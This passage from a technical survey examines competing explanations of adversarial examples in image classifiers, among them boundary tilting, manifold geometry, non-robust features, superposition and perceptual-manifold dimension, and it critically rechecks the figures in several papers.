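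In 2016, Tanay and Griffin analysed directions in which the data hardly vary. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is the size of the classifier's score divided by the length of its weight vector. Adding a large weight along a direction with little variation barely changes the scores but lengthens the weight vector, so the boundary moves closer to every image. The boundary tilts until it is nearly parallel to the data. In one of their examples, the variance along the added direction is a millionth of the variance across the original boundary. Tilting the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards that direction changes only 0.2% of the classifications but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

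"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" measured boundary tilting on handwritten 3s and 7s as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The angle was about 4° with very strong regularisation and about 83° with very weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. The weakly regularised classifiers fitted nearly every training digit by relying on directions in which the data varied little, and their adversarial perturbations were faint and grainy.

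None of these classifiers tilted along directions with no variance at all, because such directions don't help fit the training images. Boundary tilting is therefore a different mechanism from leftover weights, which are there from the start and which training fails to remove. Tilting occurs when training puts weight on directions with almost no variance in order to fit the data.

Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents the decision boundary from tilting only if the classifier works directly on pixel values. When they first rescaled the data to have the same variance in every direction, a small weight on a rescaled direction could correspond to an enormous weight on the pixels. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Random noise could too, because the rescaling had magnified directions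 that contained only rounding errors. Deep networks also transform their inputs before most of their weights apply, so weight decay may not protect them as it protects the linear model.

Haldar and colleagues describe a third mechanism, which persists after training to full convergence. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small random shift in all n dimensions. The trained network uses these shifts to help identify the clusters, which puts weight on the off-manifold directions. They prove that as the codimension grows, the attacker needs a smaller ℓ2 perturbation, and the required ℓ∞ change falls towards zero. But because the shifts differ between clusters, the extra dimensions in this model carry weak evidence about the label, spread over many coordinates, much like the 10,000 weak inputs.

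### What training points fail to cover

The explanations so far attribute the vulnerability to the classifier's weights. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, instead studied how much of the space near the manifold a training set can cover. To withstand perturbations of length ε, a classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region is like a thick tube around the manifold, and it has all n dimensions, while the manifold has fewer.

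One of their artificial tasks uses two flat 20-by-20 sheets that lie 2 apart in n-dimensional space. A grid of 450 training points puts every point of the sheets within 1 of a training point. But by their formula, balls of radius 1 around the training points cover at most 3.5/n of the tube of radius 1 (all points within 1 of a sheet), or 3.5% when n = 100. The share is small because, in high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is at a height (distance from the sheet) close to 1, where the balls are narrow. A ball reaches 1 sideways along the sheet but only 0.44 at a height of 0.9, and at a height of 1 it covers only the point directly above its centre.

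Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to argue that adversarial training is inefficient. They compare a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, with a method that guarantees correct answers only inside balls around the training points. An altered point might lie at height ε above a k-dimensional sheet, with the closest training point a distance δ to the side.

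- The point is inside a ball of radius 1 if ε² + δ² ≤ 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour classifier needs the point to be closer to its own sheet's training point than to the other sheet, which is 2 − ε away. This allows δ to be as large as 2√(1 − ε).

The number of training points needed grows as 1/δᵏ, where k is the dimension of the manifold, so the ball method needs (2/√(1 + ε))ᵏ times as many. This factor is at least 2^(k/2), which is 2 for k = 2 and 32,768 for k = 30. It depends on k but not on n or the codimension.

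In tests on the two sheets, adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier did better with only 450. The theorem assumes that the trained classifier may do anything outside the balls around the training points, but real networks aren't so arbitrary. Hardly any CIFAR-10 test images are within 8/255 of a training image at every pixel, yet the robust network that Salvatore and colleagues examined withstood attacks on 71% of the test images. Adversarial training evidently provides some robustness outside the balls, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

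Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of perturbations for networks trained to separate two concentric circles. They counted how many perturbations pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the manifold, which here is a curve. The last column gives the share of random directions that would do so, for comparison.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
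|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations were perpendicular far more often than chance would explain. But the perpendicular directions include the one straight towards the other circle, so even a network that responded only to distance from the centre would have perpendicular perturbations 100% of the time. The figures therefore don't show that the networks were especially sensitive along the unused dimensions. In codimension 500, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve, so a nearly perpendicular perturbation isn't evidence of such sensitivity either.

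### Does the boundary cling to the images?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, presents the most ambitious version of this account. In its analogy, natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, and a classifier has to separate the cats from everything else. The paper proposes that the decision boundary is almost parallel to the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it just below the cats and just above the other images. Such a boundary only has to bend slightly up or down, whereas a vertical wall cutting through the sheet would have to wind between many small clusters. In this model, an adversarial example is a cat that has moved a tiny distance through the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from all natural images, including those of the target class.

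To test this, Shamir and colleagues built artificial images on manifolds of dimension k = 128 in a space of dimension n = 3,072. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. A random direction gives a ratio of √(n/k), or about 4.9. On two curved manifolds the ratios were 33 and 18, so the networks were much more sensitive to changes off the manifold than chance would explain.

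On a flat manifold the ratio was 1.0001, so the perturbations stayed almost entirely within the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expected this, because a straight boundary within the manifold already separates the classes and dimples would bring no advantage. But the leftover weights in that network must also have been tiny, even though Melamed and colleagues later proved that leftover weights cause adversarial examples on flat manifolds. The size of this effect evidently depends a great deal on how the network is initialized and how long it trains.

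Nobody knows the manifold of real images, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They also ran some attacks that had to stay on the approximate manifold and others that had to stay off it.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ÷ on-manifold part, random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
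| Length ÷ on-manifold part, adversarial perturbation | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Off-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Share of the change in scores due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Off-manifold perturbations are far shorter than on-manifold ones, which Shamir and colleagues take as strong support for their model. But the perturbations for MNIST and ImageNet are less perpendicular to the manifold than random directions, and those for CIFAR-10 are only slightly more perpendicular. Confining an attacker to any random k-dimensional subspace also lengthens the perturbations by the same factor of about √(n/k), even if the subspace is unrelated to images.

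A nearly flat boundary with no dimples would produce the results in the rest of the table. If the network is close to linear near an image, an on-manifold attack has to be longer by the ratio in the second row, which agrees well with the third. The on-manifold part's share of the effect should be one divided by the square of that ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%. These measurements show that most of the directions an attacker can use lead off the manifold, but not that the boundary follows the manifold's shape. The autoencoder may have overestimated the manifold's number of dimensions, in which case both the measured ratios and the random ones are too low.

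To explain why people aren't fooled, Shamir and colleagues suggest that human vision has learned the manifold of natural images and interprets any picture as the nearest point on it, which would cancel an off-manifold perturbation. They didn't test this idea, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet describe the manifold precisely enough to give networks the same defence.

### Errors among the images themselves

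Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that image classifiers that had learned their task well still made errors on the manifold, as Gilmer and colleagues had found with the spheres. The unused dimensions are therefore not the whole explanation, because they account only for errors off the manifold.

Their best evidence comes from artificial images of the letters A to J. A program drew each letter in one of 1,000 fonts and then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated it. The manifold is known exactly because it consists of everything the program can draw. Ordinary attacks, which could change any pixel, moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it. Random changes would do the same, since the program has only six adjustable settings and each image has 784 pixels. The researchers then attacked the settings instead of the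 pixels, looking for a slightly different shift or rotation that the network would misclassify. They found many, though these were harder to find than in the ordinary attack.

For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold. They trained a separate image generator for each class. Each generator turned a list of ten numbers into an image, and the attacker could change each number by up to 0.3. Using one generator per class was meant to keep the altered image in its original class. The successful attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

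These generators provide weaker evidence than the artificial letters. They sometimes produced irregular characters that may not belong to the true manifold, and most of the altered faces weren't very realistic. A network that mislabels a distorted face may be reacting to the distortion, which would make the error off-manifold. Even with the artificial letters, the attacks had a limit on how much they could change the settings but not the pixels, and they usually changed the image more than ordinary attacks did. The experiments therefore show that errors exist on the manifold, but not that these errors are as close to the original images as ordinary adversarial examples.

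Another result from Stutz and colleagues supports the account. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. We would expect this if a network learns about the manifold from extra images but learns nothing about the space around it.

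### Thousands of perpendicular directions

The account is weakest at explaining transfer. In the linear example with n = 10,000, suppose two models learn the same ten useful weights from different random starting weights. A perturbation of length 0.3 along the unused directions takes the first model to its boundary. The same perturbation typically changes the second model's score by 0.03, but reaching that model's boundary requires a change of 3. Leftover random weights make each model vulnerable to different perturbations, so they can't explain transfer.

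Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of adversarial examples between networks the main remaining mystery and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help to explain it. But when the manifold fills few of the available dimensions, two boundaries can follow it perfectly and still have very different weak directions. A sheet in three dimensions has only one perpendicular line at each point, so two boundaries that follow it closely must have nearly the same weak direction. A 30-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space has 3,042 perpendicular dimensions at each point. If two networks' weak directions were random among these, they would be almost exactly at right angles to each other.

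Perturbations transfer when different networks are sensitive to similar directions, and something has to cause that similarity. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, the cluster shifts could cause it for networks with the same training data, because the off-manifold weights come from the data and not from the random initialisation. But adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different images. Memorising individual images by boundary tilting can't explain that, since another training set would require a different tilt. The shared directions would have to help predict the label in new images too, so they can't be counted as unused dimensions, however little the images vary along them.

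## Training on adversarially altered images with wrong labels

If the directions that fool many networks also help predict labels in new images, a network should be able to learn real labels from adversarial perturbations alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and their result is the hardest for a purely geometric account to explain.

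### The relabelling experiment

On CIFAR-10 the experiment went as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the systematic version, it is always the next class in a fixed order, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Use a multi-step attack to alter each image so that the network sees the new class, with a perturbation no longer than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance.
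4. Label the altered image with the new class.
5. Train a fresh network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

A perturbation of length 0.5 changes a typical colour value by 0.009, or just over two of the 256 levels, so the new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same experiment on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, with perturbations of length up to 3.

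| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, systematic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The systematic version is the more demanding test, because a network that learned only the features a person can see would label every cat "deer" and get every ordinary test image wrong. The trained network gave the true label for 43.7% of them and the shifted label for only 16.2%. Its training images included birds labelled "cat", each with a faint pattern that the first network associated with cats, and it learned to use that pattern more than the bird's visible features. Ordinary photographs of cats must contain the same pattern, or the network couldn't have recognised them.

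Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a non-robust feature. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image, and non-robust if it does not.

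In a control experiment, the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead. A new network trained on the systematic labels then gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The procedure therefore teaches true labels only when the perturbations come from a network that responds to faint patterns.

### Could the fresh network have learned something else?

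The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the experiment in August 2019, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One concern was that an attack aimed at "cat" might make an image look slightly more like a cat to a person. When the labels are random, nothing else visible predicts them, so a network could learn from even a slight resemblance. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. The model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version, so robust features can account for part of the 63.3%, and a deep network might extract more from them. After training on the systematic version, the model reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the better evidence.

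Another of his comments, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), argues that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless, fragile pattern can count as a useful non-robust feature under the definition. An attack would then reverse only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such features couldn't produce the systematic result, because the useful part would still indicate the original class and the fresh network would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

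Eric Wallace showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled data in other settings too, and suggested that the new network was copying the first network's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues accept this in one sense. If a mediocre model labels a horse on grass "frog", a second model trained on its labels may learn that green backgrounds mean frogs, which is often true. But copying the first model's features helps the second model classify ordinary images only if those features predict the real labels, and the experiment was meant to show that they do.

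### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network without carrying any pattern another network can use. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack pushed the target towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct one. He then repeated the systematic relabelling experiment with this attack and with a standard one. He allowed larger alterations than the original experiment had, up to an ℓ2 length of 2.5 or 8/255 per colour value.

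| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Fresh network gives true label | Fresh network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks have the same distance limit and fool the target almost every time, so a bound on the distance to the nearest error doesn't distinguish them. But a new network learns true labels from one set of perturbations and almost nothing about them from the other. The concentration theorems don't specify the direction of the nearest error, or whether a change in that direction resembles anything in ordinary images of the new class. If adversarial examples were arbitrary points that happened to lie across a boundary, every attack should produce results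 like Nakkiran's.

His table also shows that the original result depends on the attack. With the ordinary attack under the ℓ∞ limit, the fresh network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so it relied more on what a person can see than on the alterations. Its 23.7% accuracy on the true labels is still far above what a network using only visible content would get.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, slight noise on each pixel, and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the images, including those with wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every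 test image. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile, much as memorising noise images did to Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that removing the bugs won't be enough to make networks robust, because a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that improves it. The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Standard attacks mostly find patterns that generalise, but an attacker who avoids those patterns can still succeed.

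Nakkiran points out that someone who could imperceptibly alter training images could make a network mistake cats for birds without changing any labels. Class names are arbitrary, so the experiment also works in reverse, with every label kept correct and each training image perturbed towards the next class. By the original figures, a network trained on these images would give 43.7% of ordinary test images the label of the previous class.

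### Why one perturbation fools several networks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave the first explanation of transfer, based on its linear argument. It proposes that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because otherwise it wouldn't generalise. Networks that resemble it should therefore be sensitive to roughly the same directions.

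Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between them is c. An ℓ2 perturbation along the first vector moves the second classifier's score c times as far as it moves the first's. If c = 0.5, an attacker who can see only the first classifier needs a perturbation about twice as long to fool the second. If the weights are unrelated, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and for CIFAR-10 the perturbation would typically have to be about 55 times as long. A large n therefore makes transfer less likely unless something, most obviously the training data, aligns the weights.

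Similar weights also explain why models agree on the wrong answer. A linear classifier for digits has ten weight vectors, one per digit. A perturbation that lowers the score for 4 also raises the scores of some other digits, and the digit that gains most depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Two models with similar weights therefore tend to pick the same wrong digit.

In the 2014 tests, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer as a maxout network on 54.6% of the digits that had fooled the maxout network, and an RBF network did so on 16.0%. Among only the digits that the second model also misread, the figures were 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant share of transfer, though not all of it. Some of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike, since any classifier that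 misreads a 4 is more likely to answer 9 than 0.

The idea of non-robust features, proposed in 2019, extends this explanation to nonlinear models. Networks respond to the same faint patterns because those patterns predict labels in any sample of images. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the systematically relabelled images, which they had altered using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary images. Five designs are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues found that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't fool other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

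### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful no matter how a network learns. They compared training on labels with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

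They built versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels. They trained networks on each version with four methods, fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With contrastive learning, the ratios were 0.791 and 0.433.

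Adversarial examples also transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

The transfer result is the stronger of the two. In the non-robust dataset, each picture is mostly an unrelated image with a faint pattern added, and only the pattern is related to the label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve that pattern rather than the much more prominent picture. A network trained this way may therefore score low because the pattern is faint, even if the pattern is real. Li and colleagues also confirm that the patterns predict labels for networks trained on labels, which is what the 2019 findings concern. But their results limit the explanation of transfer, because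 the training method influences which of the patterns in the data a network uses.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how the network represents features. Many researchers think that a hidden layer represents each feature it has learned, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its units' values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time, so they rarely interfere with one another much.

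Suppose a layer represents 100 features with 20 units, using directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. The typical overlap between two directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is then about 0.2. If one feature is fully active, the layer's reading of another is off by about 0.2, an error that a unit can filter out by responding only above a threshold. But an attacker can change each of the 99 other features by 0.05, raising or lowering each one so that the reading goes up. The reading then rises by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, as much as if the feature itself were fully active. The same arithmetic applies to a linear classifier with many weak inputs.

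The gain is smaller for an attack with a fixed ℓ2 length. Changing all the features together moves the reading about 2.2 times (√(100/20)) as far as changing only the feature of interest. This factor depends on the number of features per unit, and n doesn't appear in it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension in small artificial models, but leaves open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability. They trained models to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. In their replication of the 2022 experiment, the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial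 training reduced superposition, and in the models they compared, interference between features was about twice as high without it.

The relationship between superposition and vulnerability had exceptions. Vulnerability dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

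Nobody can measure superposition directly in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values using a small number of active features. For versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders were more accurate for the more robust networks. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. A one-step attack hardly changed the number.

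This evidence fits both the superposition account and the account based on non-robust features. If adversarial training makes a network discard faint patterns, the network has fewer features left to store and should be easier to describe with an autoencoder. The robustness could then come from losing those patterns, with less superposition as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't vary superposition directly in a real network, so they can't determine how much of the vulnerability it causes.

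Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recalculate the correct answer after an attack and exclude perturbations that change it. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes.

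For this network, a formula gives the perturbation that most favours one class over another, and a multi-step attack found perturbations close to it. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, compared with 0 for random perturbations. Some agreement is to be expected, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which the attack follows.

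Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained networks came to arrange their features in the same way, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Superposition by itself thus makes each network fragile, though not necessarily in the same directions. Correlations in the training data constrain how networks arrange their features, so they can make those directions the same. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted patterns in attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the output.

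Superposition can't be the whole cause, because the 2014 softmax classifier had no hidden layer to store overlapping features in. Its ten weight vectors were in a 784-dimensional space, so they could all have been perpendicular, yet the attack still made it misclassify nearly every digit.

### What the data add to the number of dimensions

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the images but kept n and the training method the same. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took a second, unrelated training image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. They gave the altered image the first image's label. It contained the features that the adversarially trained network used, and anything else in it was unrelated to the label.

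Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under attacks of ℓ2 length 0.25. A network trained on the original images had 4.49% accuracy under the same attacks. Both networks had 3,072 inputs, so the difference came from the training images. The improvement shrinks under stronger attacks. At length 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues measured 21.85%, and Li and colleagues later measured 18.93% with a more reliable set of attacks. Both figures are far below what adversarial training achieves.

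In principle, a non-robust feature doesn't need many dimensions. For example, an input might have two coordinates. The first is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is the label times 0.01, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each coordinate alone gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights the second coordinate 100 times as heavily as the first, to make up for its smaller scale, and is right 99.8% of the time. An attacker who shifts the second coordinate by 0.04 against the label reduces that accuracy to 0.2%. The theoretical model of Ilyas and colleagues generalizes this example. In their model, vulnerability arises because the measure of distance that matters for telling the classes apart differs from the one that limits the attacker.

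Photographs probably can't carry such a precise signal in a single pixel, because camera noise and rounding to 256 levels would obscure it. A faint pattern can predict the label reliably only if it spans many pixels, so the noise averages out, as with the 10,000 weak inputs. The number of dimensions also affects how visible the attack is, because a perturbation of length 0.5 confined to one colour value would leave a visible speck.

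On this view, the geometric and data-based accounts mostly explain different things. The number of dimensions helps explain how changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer, while the data help explain which changes work, why they work on several networks, and why a new network can learn from them. But the division isn't complete. Enlarging images by copying pixels made networks with ordinary training easier to fool, even though it adds no new patterns that predict the label.

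## How much of image space a network assigns to one class

In the newest geometric account, Salvatore and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the dimension of a class's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to that class, rather than to the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. They find that this set extends through almost every dimension of image space, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. If they are right, networks will stay vulnerable until training reduces the dimension of these sets to roughly that of the set of pictures people would put in the same class.

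The perceptual manifold of a class c is the set of images x in the cube for which the network gives c a probability p(c | x) above 0.9. Strictly speaking, this set has dimension n for every network, robust or not, because the probabilities vary continuously and the set therefore includes a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. The dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues report are therefore effective dimensions, which describe how widely a sample of points from the set is spread.

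### Two measures of spread

The first measure is the participation ratio. Take the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the sample along its n principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. The ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

The ratio is 10 for a sample that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and n for one that varies equally in all directions. Directions with low variance add little to the ratio. For example, one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1 give a ratio of only about 4.

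The second measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, divides the distance from each sample point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points fill d dimensions, this ratio exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵈ. On a curve, which has one dimension, the ratio exceeds 2 half the time, but in ten dimensions it does so only once in 1,024 times. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios. It is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the figures for networks are lower bounds, even with a million samples.

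| | n | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
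| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description instead of choosing from fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and counted an image as a match if its similarity was at least 0.6. The set of matches for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the sets for real descriptions, and samples from all of these sets looked like static. But real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for simple descriptions, so the 0.6 threshold excludes nearly all the pictures that the descriptions fit.

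Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. For the most robust, the average participation ratio was about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate was about 150. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from these three classes showed recognisable animals. ImageNet networks with higher robust accuracy also had lower-dimensional sets.

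The relation is loose, though. Adversarial training gave one network 43.21% robust accuracy, much higher than a standard network's, but its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like static. Its frog set was still almost as spread out as a set can be.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why high dimension should bring a set close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues model it as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube. They ask how far another random point is from it. In the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, each coordinate adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, just as it does between two random points. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and it adds to the distance only if the ellipsoid doesn't reach that far. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's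 semi-axes, their formula is

squared distance ≈ (n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

In their example, n = 3,072 and the semi-axes are spread evenly between 6 and 30. They report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. With R = 19.3 and √(3,072/6) = 22.6, however, the formula gives about 11. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported figure is right for the model. The formula's value is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, which ignores how close the surface is to the centre along the short axes.

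These are squared distances, so the ordinary distance falls from about 22 to about 7. The longest perturbation allowed under the usual CIFAR-10 limit is 1.74, so even with every dimension filled, the ellipsoid is four times that far away.

The model also depends on the ellipsoid's size. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions and the highest possible participation ratio, yet it is about 21.6 away from a typical random point. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't predict the distance, and they chose the semi-axes so that the ellipsoid's volume matches their estimate for a fragile network's set.

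A high-dimensional set of images can also be close to random static but far from real images. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-noise images splits the cube of possible images roughly in half, so each class spreads through practically all 10,000 dimensions. Random static is usually within 0.3 of the classifier's boundary, but the real images are 35 away and have no adversarial examples.

### Does high dimension cause fragility or restate it?

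Salvatore and colleagues generated each sample by starting from random static and following the gradient towards the class in small steps, stopping as soon as the network was more than 90% confident. A fragile network reaches that confidence almost at once, so its samples are only slightly altered static. They spread through as many dimensions as static does, whatever the shape of the set they end up in.

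A million images of pure static, with no network involved, would give participation ratios close to those of the standard network and the ResNet-50. The ratio for static would be about n/(1 + n/1,000,000). For n = 3,072 this is 3,063, compared with about 3,060 for the standard network. For n = 150,528 it is about 130,800, compared with over 130,000 for the ResNet-50. CLIP's 135,000 is slightly higher than a million static images would give, so static can't be the full explanation for CLIP. In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues describe the standard network's samples as effectively white noise.

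Starting from photographs would probably give a much lower dimension. An attacker can turn almost any photograph into a confident "cat" with a perturbation too small to affect the spread of the sample. The participation ratio would be close to that of the photographs, so the measured dimension of the same set in the same network could be a few dozen or 3,060, depending on the starting images. Another appendix describes a search from photographs for the truck class. It reports distances that closely track those from static and are slightly shorter, which supports using static to measure distance, but it doesn't report the dimension of the new samples.

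The lower figures for robust networks are also hard to interpret, because the participation ratio falls when samples have to travel further in similar directions. Suppose each sample is static plus a random displacement within ten directions that all the samples share. With n = 3,072, the ratio depends on the typical length of the displacement as follows:

| Length of the displacement | Participation ratio |
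|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 1.74 | about 2,950 |
| 5 | about 900 |
| 10 | about 120 |

The samples in every row still contain the full static in all 3,072 dimensions, so a ratio of 120 doesn't show that the set is narrow. For the lowest-dimensional sets that Salvatore and colleagues measured, the search ended at a distance of about 24 from its starting point (a squared distance of about 600), which is further than the typical distance between two random images. Their sampling method would automatically produce some of the link between dimension and distance, which they present as a successful prediction.

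It probably doesn't produce all of it. Samples from the more robust networks contain less static and more of the smooth, large-scale patterns found in photographs. The two-neighbour estimate is also lower for these networks, although it was still rising when the number of samples reached one million.

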